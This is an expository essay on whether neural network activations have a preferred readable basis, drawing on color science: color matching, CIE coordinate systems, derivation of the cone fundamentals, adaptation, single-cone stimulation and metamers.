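# Whether Neural Representations Have a Preferred Readable Basis, in Light of Color Science

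## What a basis is, and four ways one can be preferred

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The list that one layer produces for one input is an *activation vector*. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work, study these vectors to find out what a network represents about its input. They first have to choose a coordinate system, because the same vector has different numbers in different systems, just as a spot in a city has different coordinates along the compass directions and along the street grid. The problem of the preferred basis is whether one of these coordinate systems is the right one for reading what the network represents, and if so, what makes it right.

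Two numbers are enough to show the difficulty. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and has to determine whether both are true. It first computes two hidden values:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It then adds the two, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is above zero. For the input (0, 1), the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and neither matches an input. If we turn the two axes by 20 degrees, the same vector has the coordinates 0 and 1, which are the inputs.

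| Input | Hidden vector on the original axes (h₁, h₂) | Same vector on the turned axes (y₁, y₂) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1.80, false |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | (1, 0) | −0.52, false |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) | −1.20, false |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) | 0.08, true |

Both columns describe the same network, but it appears to mix its two inputs if you look only at h₁ and to keep them separate if you look only at y₁.

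Color vision poses the same problem with three numbers. The human retina has three types of cone cell, most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths (L, M and S). Each type adds up the light that reaches it, weighted by its sensitivity to each wavelength, so a whole spectrum is reduced to three responses. Suppose some light gives L = 0.6, M = 0.4 and S = 0.1, in arbitrary units. One sum and two contrasts hold the same information, L + M = 1.0, L − M = 0.2 and S − (L + M) = −0.9, because the original three numbers can be calculated from them. Nineteenth-century scientists disagreed about which kind of description fits color. Hermann von Helmholtz, following Thomas Young, explained color by three kinds of receptor, while Ewald Hering explained it by opposed pairs, red against green and yellow against blue. Color science has been working out what each side got right ever since. It is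 a useful place to test ideas about networks whose activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, because the color code has only three and researchers have access to the cells.

### Coordinates, layers and rotations

A *basis* for a *d*-dimensional space is a set of *d* independent directions. Every vector in the space is a weighted sum of those directions in exactly one way, and the weights are its coordinates. Changing the basis multiplies the coordinates by an invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo.

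A *rotation* is a change of basis that preserves all lengths and angles, like the 20-degree turn above (mathematicians call its matrix orthogonal, and the term here includes mirror reflections). The move from cone responses to sums and contrasts is a more general invertible map, which stretches the space and tilts the axes against each other. It turns the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.1), which has length 0.73, into (1.0, 0.2, −0.9), which has length 1.36. Every invertible map preserves whether some weighted sum of the coordinates can recover a property of the input, but only rotations are sure to preserve how similar two inputs' representations are, as judged by distance or angle.

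Most layers in a network multiply the incoming vector **x** by a matrix of learned weights *W*, then apply a nonlinear function *f* to each coordinate of the result separately: **h** = *f*(*W***x**). A common choice for *f* is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Here, a *neuron* is a coordinate to which the network applies *f* separately. h₁ and h₂ in the small example are not neurons, because the network applies no function to them individually.

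A *feature* is a property of the input that a network is thought to represent, such as the presence of fur in a photograph. Most current work assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction, and that the activation vector extends further in that direction the more strongly the property holds. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the example of a gender direction among word vectors, found by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man". A feature's direction doesn't have to line up with a coordinate axis.

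Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain a *residual stream*, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers read and write through weight matrices, and between layers no function acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time.

Suppose a linear network has two layers, the first computing a hidden vector **h** = *W***x** and the second an output *V***h**. For any rotation *R*, we can replace *W* with *RW* and *V* with *VR*⁻¹. The hidden vector becomes *R***h**, which has different coordinates, but the output stays the same because *VR*⁻¹*RW***x** = *VW***x**. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that a single hidden coordinate in such a network could represent any feature without changing the outputs.

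### Units and patterns

Paul Smolensky worked out the limits of this freedom in a 1986 chapter, "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models". PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, a group of cognitive scientists' name for their neural-network models of the mind. In many of these models, a concept corresponded to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit took part in many patterns. A state of the network could therefore be described by how active each unit was or by how strongly each pattern was present. If there are as many independent patterns as units, the patterns form a basis, and converting between the two descriptions is a change of basis.

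In a linear network, the next state is **u**′ = *W***u**. If **p** = *P***u** gives the strengths of the patterns, then **p**′ = (*PWP*⁻¹)**p**. This law has the same form as the first, with a different matrix. Each pattern's new strength is a weighted sum of the old strengths, just as each unit's new activity is a weighted sum of the old activities. The equations therefore don't show which set of coordinates the designer wired up. Smolensky concluded that the two descriptions are interchangeable for a linear network.

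When a nonlinear function *f* follows the weighted sum, the law for units stays simple, because *f* acts on each unit independently of the others. The law for patterns becomes **p**′ = *P f*(*WP*⁻¹**p**), with *f* between two changes of basis, and patterns can then interfere with each other. For example, suppose there are two units, *f* is tanh, the weights are left out, and the patterns are A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1). If only A is present, with strength 1, both units have the value 1. Tanh turns each into 0.76, so A comes out with strength 0.76. If A and B are both present with strength 1, the units have the values 2 and 0. Tanh turns these into 0.96 and 0, which is A with strength 0.48 plus B with strength 0.48. Adding B cuts A's output strength by more than a third, although no weight connects them.

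The equivalence fails more badly the more the function curves. With strengths of 0.1 instead of 1, B lowers A's output by about one percent, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. Smolensky therefore held that laws about patterns can remain approximately true in nonlinear networks, especially since the learned knowledge is in the weights, which are the linear part.

Both sides of the debate can draw on this chapter. It gives a reason to treat units as special, since the exact mechanics are simple only in terms of units. Geiger and colleagues take from it the proposal that a basis other than the units can reveal structure that a person can interpret. The two ideas are compatible unless we assume that the coordinates in which a mechanism is simplest are also the ones in which its contents make sense.

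### Four senses of "preferred"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "privileged", which researchers use to mean different things. Guda, who published a study of transformer residual streams in 2026, asks what should be required of a set of directions before calling it privileged. There are at least four possible requirements, each with its own test, and an axis can meet one while failing another.

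An axis is *architecturally privileged* if the network's own operations act on it differently from other directions. We can test for this by rotating the activation vectors, adjusting the weights on either side to compensate, and checking whether a network of the same form still computes the same function. If this works for every rotation, no axis is privileged. With a tanh layer, it works only for rotations that reorder the neurons or flip their signs. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses "privileged basis" in this sense. A function that acts on each coordinate separately "breaks the symmetry" between directions, which may encourage features to align with the axes during training, but the paper stresses that features often lie elsewhere. An untrained tanh network is the clearest example of architectural privilege without readability. Its neurons are already the coordinates on which tanh acts,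 but its weights are random, so there is no reason to expect a person to find anything worth describing in the neurons' values.

An axis is *statistically privileged* if activations spread along it differently from how they spread along random directions. The test compares some property of the activation vectors' coordinates before and after a random rotation, so it doesn't require access to the weights. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, whose kurtosis is 3. A higher value means that some coordinates have far more extreme values than expected by chance, which shows that the axes are special. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out special axes, because the features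 themselves could happen to follow a Gaussian distribution.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) checks whether activations cluster around the axes that the architecture singles out. They might instead cluster around directions well away from those axes, or not cluster at all, so even where the architecture treats neurons specially, we have to measure whether the activations reflect this. Activations can also favor axes that the architecture does not single out. Elhage and colleagues trained a transformer in which no operation on the residual stream depended on the choice of axes, yet the stream had very heavy tails on its original coordinates. When they rotated the stream and compensated in the weights, the model's error barely changed. Those axes were statistically but not architecturally privileged, so something in training, outside the function the model computes, must have singled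 them out.

An axis is *causally privileged* if later computation uses its value separately from the values on the other axes. Observation alone cannot establish this, so researchers intervene on the network, and the standard method is the *interchange intervention*. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy one coordinate's value from the source run into the base run, and check whether the output changes as it should if that coordinate carried the variable in question.

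In the small network from the beginning, the choice of axes decides whether the test succeeds. One hypothesis is that h₁ carries the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, changing the first input from "false" to "true" should make the output "true". Copying h₁ from the source into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is "false" and the hypothesis fails. Copying y₁ on the turned axes instead changes the vector to (1, 1) in those coordinates, which is (0.60, 1.28) in the original ones. The result is 0.08, so the output is "true". Geiger and colleagues point out that the earlier failure was spurious, caused by an arbitrary choice of axes. The turned axes are causally privileged but not architecturally privileged, because this network has no nonlinear function between its hidden values and its output sum, and so its architecture favors no basis for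 the hidden layer.

Two limits of the test are visible even at this size. First, any turn from about 14 to about 23 degrees, not only 20, gives the right answer for every combination of base and source inputs, because the output only has to fall on the correct side of zero. Second, the test needs a hypothesis about which variables to look for, so any axis that passes is an axis *for* some proposed variable.

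In larger networks nobody can guess the rotation, so Geiger and colleagues find it with a procedure they call distributed alignment search. It uses gradient descent, the same method of small repeated corrections that trains networks. In one experiment, a network had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The search found directions that behaved in every intervention like the variables "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal". In a second experiment, on a language model, the search found a perfect match for the variable "the first word entails the second", as *dog* entails *mammal*. But those directions broke down into separate representations of the two words. The model was storing both words together, so the entailment label was wrong even though it had passed every causal test.

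Guda used a rougher intervention on language models and came closer to a claim about privilege in general. Guda set aside the direction corresponding to the model's predicted next token (a word or piece of a word) and sorted the remaining directions into groups by how much activations varied along them across prompts. Guda then scrambled one group at a time with a fixed random rotation while the model wrote its answer. Scrambling the group with the most variation changed the first token for 64 percent of prompts, while scrambling a random 12-dimensional group left the text unchanged for about 23 tokens on average. Some of that gap may arise simply because scrambling directions with large variation moves the activation vector further. The finding also concerns whole groups of directions that shift with each prediction, so it doesn't show whether particular axes within a group are preferred.

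Finally, an axis is *readable* if a person can describe what its individual values mean and predict them for new inputs. People find themes in almost any list of examples, so one should write the description from some inputs, use it to predict values on others, and compare the score with the score for random directions. The gender direction among word vectors is readable without being architecturally privileged, since *Toy Models of Superposition* treats word vectors as a space with no special axes. An axis can also be readable without being causally privileged. If a neuron tracks perfectly whether a photograph shows daylight but all its outgoing weights are set to zero, a person can still read it even though nothing in the network depends on it.

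Readability is more complicated for color because there are two kinds of reader. A scientist with a light's spectrum and a table of cone sensitivities can predict an L cone's response quite precisely. The person seeing the light cannot report that response, but can say whether a yellow looks slightly green. So far, neural networks have mostly been read from the outside, as the scientist reads the cone.

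A readable *basis* is also harder to establish than a readable direction. A basis for a thousand-dimensional space needs a thousand directions, and many of the best-known successes in interpretability are findings about single directions.

### Three claims about networks

Three views about the right way to read a network compete in the literature, and they predict different things.

The neuron-alignment claim is that features line up with individual neurons, so that one neuron responds to fur and another to grass. Its supporters expect a basis privileged by the architecture to be privileged in the other ways too. In layers that apply a function to each coordinate separately, neurons should be easier to describe than random directions, and changing one neuron should change one property of the output. The coordinates of the residual stream should have neither advantage. If the tendency to align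 with the axes is strong, two networks that start from different random weights should also end up with matching neurons, which *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls the "convergent basis hypothesis". The corresponding view in color science would be that the colors people see line up with the three cone types.

The rotation-invariance claim holds that only properties unchanged by every rotation matter: lengths, angles, distances between activation vectors, and whatever a weighted sum can recover from those vectors. A weak version says that the choice of axes doesn't affect what a later stage can extract if that stage consists of weighted sums with freely adjustable weights, and this is true. The strong version says that trained networks have no special axes, and it could be false. On the strong version, as *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* observes, a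 single neuron carries no significant information, and it should do no better than a random direction on any test of reading or intervention. Rotating the axes of one network should also leave its similarity to another network unchanged. Checking this requires a similarity measure that responds to rotation, since one that ignores rotation would show no change even if the networks had special axes. Color matching is the classic case for rotation invariance, because any three independent combinations of the cone responses predict the same matches.

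Under the sparse-dictionary claim, the units are the members of a *dictionary*, a set of directions that is usually *overcomplete*, meaning larger than the number of dimensions. If a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, in overlapping directions (*superposition*), a basis has too few axes to give each feature its own. But with an overcomplete dictionary, the same vector can be described in more than one way. Suppose the dictionary for a plane contains east, north and northeast. The vector (1, 1) is one step east plus one step north, but it is also 1.41 steps northeast. The usual rule for choosing between descriptions is sparsity, which favors the one that uses the fewest directions, here northeast alone. Researchers fit such dictionaries to activations with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each vector from a few directions.

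If these dictionaries contain a network's *true* units, their directions should be more readable than neurons and should have separate effects under intervention. Most importantly, a second fit to the same activations from a different random start should find the same directions. If two quite different dictionaries reconstructed the activations equally well, sparsity would have given a convenient description without showing which units the network has.

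## Color coordinates: what matching experiments settle and leave open

Color matching is the best case for the view that the choice of axes doesn't matter, because scientists learned to measure color long before they knew which axes the eye uses. In the method that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell reported in 1860, an observer only has to judge whether two patches of light look the same. Usually, a test light fills one half of a small disc, and a mixture of three fixed lights, the *primaries*, fills the other. The observer adjusts the strength of each primary until the halves look identical, and the three settings become the test light's coordinates. Any three lights can serve as primaries, provided that no mixture of two matches the third. In *Deriving the cone fundamentals*, Wandell, Goossens and Brainard (2024) replotted Maxwell's measurements of himself and his wife, which agree fairly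 well with the curves that engineers use today.

A mixture of three primary lights is often too pale to match a pure test light. Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, give the example of Stiles and Burch's measurements, which used red, green and blue primaries at 645, 526 and 444 nanometers (nm). No mixture of these is as vivid as a pure blue-green light near 490 nm. The observer instead adds the red primary to the test light to make it paler, then matches the result with green and blue alone. The experimenter records the red setting as a negative number. This happens with every set of real primaries, because the sensitivities of the three cone types overlap and no real light excites one type by itself. If we repeat the match for pure lights of equal energy across the spectrum and plot the three settings against wavelength, we get three curves called the *color matching functions*.

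In 1853 the mathematician Hermann Grassmann set out the regularities that make such curves useful, which in modern form are four laws. If light A matches light B, then B matches A (symmetry). If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C (transitivity). If A matches B, they still match when both become *n* times as strong (proportionality). If A matches B and C matches D, then A and C together match B and D together (additivity). Proportionality and additivity make matching a linear operation, so we can calculate the coordinates of any light from the curves. To get the red coordinate, we multiply the light's energy at each wavelength by the red curve's value there and add up the products. We do the same for green and blue.

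Brainard and Stockman report that the laws of color matching hold well in extensive tests, but a set of color-matching curves applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Curves for a two-degree patch, about the width of two fingernails at arm's length, don't quite fit a ten-degree patch, partly because a yellowish pigment covers the center of the retina and thins out around it.

### Why matches leave nine numbers open

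Let **f** be a list of a light's energy at *N* wavelengths, and let *S* be a table with *N* rows and three columns that holds the sensitivities of the three cone types. The cone responses are *S*ᵀ**f**. If the columns of *P* are the spectra of the primaries and **a** holds the observer's three settings, the mixture is *P***a**. A match means that both sides give the same cone responses:

*S*ᵀ**f** = *S*ᵀ*P***a**, and therefore **a** = (*S*ᵀ*P*)⁻¹*S*ᵀ**f**

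In *Digital Color Imaging*, Sharma and Trussell use this derivation to show that the matching functions are an invertible linear transformation of the cone sensitivities. The transformation depends on *S*ᵀ*P*, a 3 by 3 matrix of the responses of three cone types to three primaries. The experimenter knows **a** but not the nine entries of this matrix, and further matching by the same observer cannot determine them. For any invertible matrix *M*, the columns of *SM* are three independent combinations of the cone sensitivities. Two lights give equal responses under *SM* exactly when they do under *S*, so both predict the same matches. *Derivation of human chromatic discrimination ability from an information-theoretical notion of distance* (2016) accordingly treats all such coordinate systems as equally valid.

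The standard coordinates of color science are a good example. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination, known by its French initials CIE, combined matches from ten observers of William David Wright and seven of John Guild into an average "standard observer". It published the result for red, green and blue primaries at 700, 546.1 and 435.8 nm, and again in a second system called XYZ. To convert from one to the other, we calculate:

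X = 2.7689R + 1.7517G + 1.1302B  
Y = 1.0000R + 4.5907G + 0.0601B  
Z = 0.0000R + 0.0565G + 5.5943B

A pure light of 500 nm has the RGB coordinates −7.173, 8.536 and 4.776 (the standard table's values times 100). Its X is −19.86 + 14.95 + 5.40 = 0.49, and in the same way Y is 32.30 and Z is 27.20. The negative R means that the observer has to add 7.173 units of red to the test light, after which 8.536 units of green and 4.776 units of blue match it. Both sides of that match have the same coordinates in either system:

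| Light | R, G, B | X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| 500 nm test light | −7.173, 8.536, 4.776 | 0.49, 32.30, 27.20 |
| Test light plus 7.173 units of red | 0, 8.536, 4.776 | 20.35, 39.47, 27.20 |
| 8.536 units of green plus 4.776 units of blue | 0, 8.536, 4.776 | 20.35, 39.47, 27.20 |

The same holds for every pair of lights. Equal coordinates stay equal when we multiply them by a matrix, and because this matrix has an inverse, unequal coordinates stay unequal.

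Converting from RGB to XYZ coordinates changes the angles between colors. The red and green primaries are at right angles in RGB but about 49 degrees apart in XYZ. Matching data fit both systems equally well, so they leave these angles undetermined. The rotation-invariance claim leaves less open, because rotations preserve angles. A researcher who compares networks by the angles between activation vectors is therefore assuming a way of measuring angles that no set of linear readouts could establish.

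### Why the CIE chose XYZ

The CIE introduced the second system because the negative stretches of the RGB curves led to mistakes in 1931, when people did these calculations by desk calculator. It looked for a transformation that made all three curves non-negative, and infinitely many do. According to Sharma and Trussell, the CIE narrowed the choice by making the Y curve equal to the *luminous efficiency function*, which gives the eye's relative sensitivity to energy at each wavelength. A light's brightness could then be read from Y alone. The CIE also scaled the curves so that a light with equal energy at every wavelength has X = Y = Z.

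None of these conditions refers to a cell in the eye. The primaries that go with XYZ are what color scientists call imaginary, meaning that no physical light could serve as one. To make the X primary, we would have to mix about 1.27 parts of red with *minus* 0.28 parts of green. It would also have zero luminance, since its Y coordinate is zero.

The Y axis also had an empirical flaw. Wright and Guild measured only the ratios of the primaries, and the CIE filled in the missing absolute amounts by assuming that some weighted sum of the matching functions equaled its 1924 luminous efficiency curve. Brainard and Stockman note that this curve is far too insensitive at short wavelengths. The 1931 system is still widely used because so many data and instruments depend on it. A coordinate system can remain useful for specifying colors even if we learn nothing from it about the mechanism behind them.

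### How evidence from outside matching found the cones

Thomas Young proposed in 1802 that three primaries are enough to match colors because the retina has three kinds of light-sensitive element. Helmholtz at first thought trichromacy was wrong, and the physicist David Brewster held that color was a physical property of light. Wandell and colleagues describe how Maxwell answered both by matching colors with three primaries and showing that a colored filter in front of two matching lights could make them differ. This would be impossible if the lights were physically the same, so the number three came from the observer.

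The number of dimensions doesn't determine the axes. Young's three receptors and Hering's opposed pairs predict the same matches if each set of signals is an invertible recombination of the other. Wandell and colleagues point out that even if the eye's pigments had worked as Hering proposed, Maxwell's curves would still have served color photography.

To get from matching functions to the sensitivities of the cones (the *cone fundamentals*), we need the nine numbers in *S*ᵀ*P*. Brainard and Stockman drop one because S cones barely respond to long wavelengths, so their response to the red primary is effectively zero. They drop three more if we need only the shape of each sensitivity curve and not its height, which leaves five.

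Arthur König, a student of Helmholtz, saw that color-blind observers could supply the missing information. *Dichromats* need only two primaries to match any light. Protanopes lack L cones, deuteranopes lack M cones and tritanopes lack S cones. If their remaining cones are the same as everyone else's, two lights that match for a protanope but not for a person with normal vision differ only in their effect on L cones. The difference between the lights is then a direction that changes only L. Deuteranopes and tritanopes give the other two directions, and the three directions determine the cone axes up to their scale.

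Wandell and colleagues reach the same axes without data from observers with normal vision. A protanope's two matching functions are combinations of the M and S sensitivities, so they span the plane of M and S. A tritanope's functions span the plane of L and M. The two planes intersect in a line, which gives the M sensitivity up to a scale factor. In symbols, we look for weights **x** and **y** such that *C*ₚ**x** = *C*ₜ**y**, where *C*ₚ and *C*ₜ hold the two observers' matching functions. Changing the primaries changes an observer's matching functions but not the plane they span, so the primaries can differ between observers and don't have to be known. Wandell and colleagues applied this method to measurements that Wright and F. H. G. Pitt had published between the 1930s and 1950s. The resulting sensitivity curves agreed with the modern standard to within about 0.1 log units, or 26 percent,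 over most of the spectrum, but the fit was worse for M below 500 nm and for L below 475 nm. They also had to replace one curve from the old data that looked like a mistake.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption about color blindness. Any two different planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space cross in a line, so the calculation will produce three axes whatever dichromats lack. If inherited color blindness removed a later channel that combines cone signals, we would get the axes of those channels and might mistake them for receptors. Stockman and Mollon had doubts about relying on dichromats because some observers who behave as dichromats with small patches show a weak form of three-color vision with large ones, and some may carry hybrid pigment genes. They instead tested people with normal vision, measuring the faintest flash each person could detect against a colored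 background, and obtained L and M curves that resembled those from dichromats.

Researchers later removed most of the doubt by sequencing the pigment genes and selecting dichromats who lacked one pigment. In 2000 Stockman and Sharpe based their estimates of the L and M curves on nine protanopes and 20 deuteranopes of known genotype. Physiologists also measured cones directly, for instance by recording a cone's electrical current under light of different wavelengths. Those recordings don't depend on the loss assumption, and Wandell and colleagues call their agreement with color matching "one of the clearest connections in all of neuroscience".

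In 2006 the CIE adopted the estimates of Stockman and Sharpe as a standard. Stockman and Rider (2023), in *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*, give the conversion from the ten-degree matching functions of Stiles and Burch:

L = 2.8462R + 11.0925G + B  
M = 0.1689R + 8.2659G + B  
S = 0.0106G + B

Nobody knows the absolute size of the responses, so the CIE could scale each row freely and made every blue coefficient 1. The evidence fixed the directions of the axes but not the units along them. In 2015 the CIE also defined a new XYZ system from the cone curves. Y is a sum of L and M, Z is a multiple of S, and X is 1.95L − 1.41M + 0.36S for the two-degree observer. These formulas relate the convenient axes exactly to the physiological ones, and X, at least, does not correspond to any cone.

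The standard axes are also averages over people. Stockman and Rider explain that the L pigment comes in two common versions that differ by one amino acid and have peak sensitivities 2.7 nm apart. The standard L curve mixes them in a 56:44 ratio, so it describes a population more accurately than it does any individual's eye.

In the terms used for networks, the cone axes are architecturally privileged because the eye's first processing step acts on L, M and S separately, much as a layer applies its activation function to each neuron separately. A cone's electrical response depends only on how many photons it absorbs per second, whatever their wavelength, so a single cone is color-blind.

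### Adaptation as a test of the axes

After a few minutes under a yellowish lamp, white paper looks white again. To explain this, the physiologist Johannes von Kries proposed that each cone type adjusts its sensitivity according to how strongly the prevailing light stimulates it. In cone coordinates, this adjustment divides each of the L, M and S responses to a surface by the same cone type's response to the lamp.

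Ordinary matches cannot test this proposal, because two lights that produce the same cone responses still produce the same signals after any change of gain. Matched lights do generally keep matching in a new setting, even though the appearance of both changes. Testing the proposal requires *asymmetric* matches, in which the observer compares lights seen in different settings, such as under different lamps.

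Such experiments can bear on the choice of axes, because separate gains are separate in only one basis, up to reordering and rescaling its axes. If *D* is a diagonal matrix with the three gains, the same adaptation in coordinates recombined by *T* is *TDT*⁻¹. When the three gains differ, this matrix is diagonal only if *T* just reorders or rescales the axes. For example, suppose that a reddish lamp halves the gain of the L cones and leaves the M cones unchanged. A light with L = M = 0.5 then gives signals of 0.25 and 0.5, so its value on the contrast axis L − M changes from 0 to −0.25. A gain on that axis could not have caused this change, because it would have left the value at zero. In coordinates made of sums and contrasts, this adaptation therefore mixes channels.

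The formula is therefore a different hypothesis in each coordinate system. *ProLab* (2020), which proposes a color space for imaging, writes von Kries's model as a division of the XYZ coordinates by those of the light source. That may be good enough for engineering, but it no longer describes three cone types that adapt independently.

Applying a separate gain to each cone response corrects for a change of lamp reasonably well, but a different basis does better. In simulations with real lamps, real surfaces and human cone sensitivities, it comes close to the best possible correction. The method recombines the three cone responses into three new ones, applies a separate gain to each, and converts back. Color scientists call this *spectral sharpening* because the new long- and medium-wavelength sensors respond to narrower bands of the spectrum than the L and M cones do. The short-wavelength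 sensor hardly changes.

Narrow sensors make it easier to correct for a change in lighting by adjusting each sensor's gain. In a world with only two wavelengths, if a new lamp doubles the energy at the first and leaves the second unchanged, a sensor that responds equally to both will double its response to a surface that reflects only the first. Its response to a surface that reflects only the second will stay the same, so no single gain can correct for the new lamp on both surfaces. A sensor that responds only to the first wavelength will double its response to every surface that reflects it, so halving the gain corrects them all. The L and M cones have broad, overlapping sensitivities, and sharpening removes some of the overlap by subtracting one cone's signal from another's.

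Researchers use genes and recordings to determine which signals the retina's cones produce. They use simulations to find the sharpened sensors, which are the coordinates that would make one task easiest if each had its own gain. The simulations alone are not evidence that people adapt along those coordinates. Similarly, finding a basis in which a useful operation becomes simple does not by itself show that a neural network performs that operation.

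### The direction that produces a color and the weights that read it

So far "axis" has meant two things. One is a primary, a light that moves the mixture in a certain direction as we add more of it. The other is a matching function, a set of weights, one per wavelength, that we apply to a light to find how much of that primary is needed to match it. The two sets are *dual bases*. If the columns of *P* are the primaries and the columns of *A* are their matching functions, then *P*ᵀ*A* is the identity matrix. For example, the red matching function gives 1 for the red primary and 0 for green or blue. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments*, use the same relation to change coordinates. They write the new primaries in the old coordinates as the columns of a matrix, then use its inverse to convert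 colors to the new coordinates.

Because the weights come from the inverse, we can't find one primary's weights without knowing the other primaries. For example, if the primaries in a plane are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are (1, −1) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. If we replace the second primary with (0, 1), its weights stay the same, but the weights for the first primary change to (1, 0).

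For perpendicular axes of unit length, the directions and the weights are identical, so the difference is easy to miss if we think only about rotations. Interpretability researchers use a set of weights, called a *linear probe*, to read a property from an activation vector. To change the output by adding a vector to the activations, they need a direction that produces the property. If the network's features aren't perpendicular, good weights for reading may be a poor direction for steering.

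The M cone's pigment absorbs best at about 530 nm, which is green, but green light also excites L cones. Inverting the CIE's conversion above gives the M primary, the light that would excite only M cones, as one unit of the Stiles and Burch green minus 3.89 units of red and 0.01 units of blue. The subtracted red cancels the effect on L cones. No lamp emits negative red, so this light cannot exist, even though we can measure the M cone's sensitivity curve in a living eye.

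### Aiming light at single cones

Another way to get an M signal is to aim the light only at M cones. Researchers had already excited one or two cones at a time, but Stockman and Rider wrote in 2023 that how people would perceive colors produced this way was still an open question. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried it on a patch large enough for color matching. For each of five subjects, they first mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones about four degrees from the center of gaze and identified each as L, M or S. They then tracked the eye's movements with infrared light and fired 100,000 tiny laser pulses per second at chosen cones. The subject saw a square less than one degree wide, and its color depended on which cones the pulses hit, although the laser's wavelength never changed.

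Fong and colleagues named the color of pure M-cone stimulation "olo." When the researchers aimed light only at M cones, subjects saw a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before. In the decisive test, subjects compared the olo square with nearly single-wavelength laser light that they could tune. They could match the two only after adding white to the olo square, and the matching wavelengths fell between 501 and 512 nm. Single-wavelength light lies at the edge of the range of natural colors, so a color that has to be diluted with white to match it must lie outside that range.

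As a control, the experimenters sometimes shifted each pulse by about two cones, so that it hit the wrong cell. The colors then looked closer to the laser's ordinary color. Subjects could also tell the orientation of a red line on an olo background when the pulses were on target, but could only guess when the pulses were off target. The sample was small, and three of the five subjects were coauthors who knew the study's purpose. They did not know which condition they were seeing, however, so the control makes expectation an unlikely explanation for the results.

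The experiment aimed to stimulate M cones alone, but light also reached other cones. Fong and colleagues fitted a model of stray light to the matches and estimated that only a third of the light captured by cones stayed in the target cells. In the model, the other two thirds falls on neighboring cones in proportion to how common each type is. One subject's retina had 60 percent L cones, 32 percent M and 8 percent S, so by this model M cones would have received about 55 percent of the light and L cones about 40 percent. This was enough to produce a color outside the natural range, but no one has yet seen the color that M cones alone would produce.

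The experiment is strong evidence that the cone types are separate causes of color. It also shows that an axis can be causally privileged without being readable by introspection. Subjects looking at nearly the best M signal ever produced did not report a simple new sensation. They described olo as "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish", words they also use for other colors, and so as something close to a mixture. The exact hue is somewhat uncertain because adding white can shift it, but subjects still described the color along axes other than the cone axes.

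### What a claimed network basis would have to show

A high score on a linear probe shows that the information is present, just as successful color matches showed that three numbers were enough to specify a color. Neither result identifies a preferred set of axes. The probe's weights can be adjusted to suit any basis, so a high score is not evidence for neurons over any other set of axes.

Genetics and cone physiology settled the choice of coordinates for color because both treat L, M and S separately, whatever coordinates a scientist uses. A missing gene removes one pigment and leaves the other two in place, and each cone responds only to the photons it absorbs. Anyone who proposes a basis for a network should be able to name something comparable. One candidate is the activation function, which a layer applies to each neuron separately.

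The comparison with color-blindness is limited because a researcher can delete or amplify any direction in a network equally easily, whereas biologists could not choose which receptor a protanope would lack. The protanope's loss was therefore evidence about how the eye is built. If deleting a direction in a network changes the output in the predicted way, that direction matters for that output, but a neighboring direction or a different set of axes might have worked as well. An intervention supports a particular basis only if the researcher also tries it on recombined axes and gets a worse result.

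## Metamers and the directions a readout cannot see

Color matching determines which differences between lights have no effect on the eye, though it leaves the choice of axes open. *Metamers* are lights with different spectra that produce the same three cone responses, so they look the same color. Screens and color photographs depend on them. For example, a screen can show the yellow of a lemon by mixing red and green light, even though the mixture's spectrum is very different from the lemon's.

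The cone responses to a light **f** are *S*ᵀ**f**, where *S* is again the matrix of cone sensitivities. Two lights **f** and **g** are metamers if *S*ᵀ**f** = *S*ᵀ**g**, or equivalently *S*ᵀ(**f** − **g**) = 0. Their difference then lies in the *null space* of *S*ᵀ, which contains every change to a light that leaves all three responses the same. If we measure spectra every 10 nm from 400 to 700 nm, each light is a list of 31 numbers, and the null space has 31 − 3 = 28 dimensions.

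A smaller eye makes this easier to follow. Suppose light comes in four bands and the eye has three sensors, each of which adds up two neighboring bands:

| Sensor weights | Response to (2, 2, 2, 2) | Response to (3, 1, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The two lights differ by (1, −1, 1, −1). Each sensor covers one band that goes up by 1 and one that goes down by 1, so its response stays the same. Any other change that leaves all three responses the same is a multiple of this one, so the metamers of (2, 2, 2, 2) are the lights (2 + *t*, 2 − *t*, 2 + *t*, 2 − *t*). No light has negative energy, so *t* must lie between −2 and 2.

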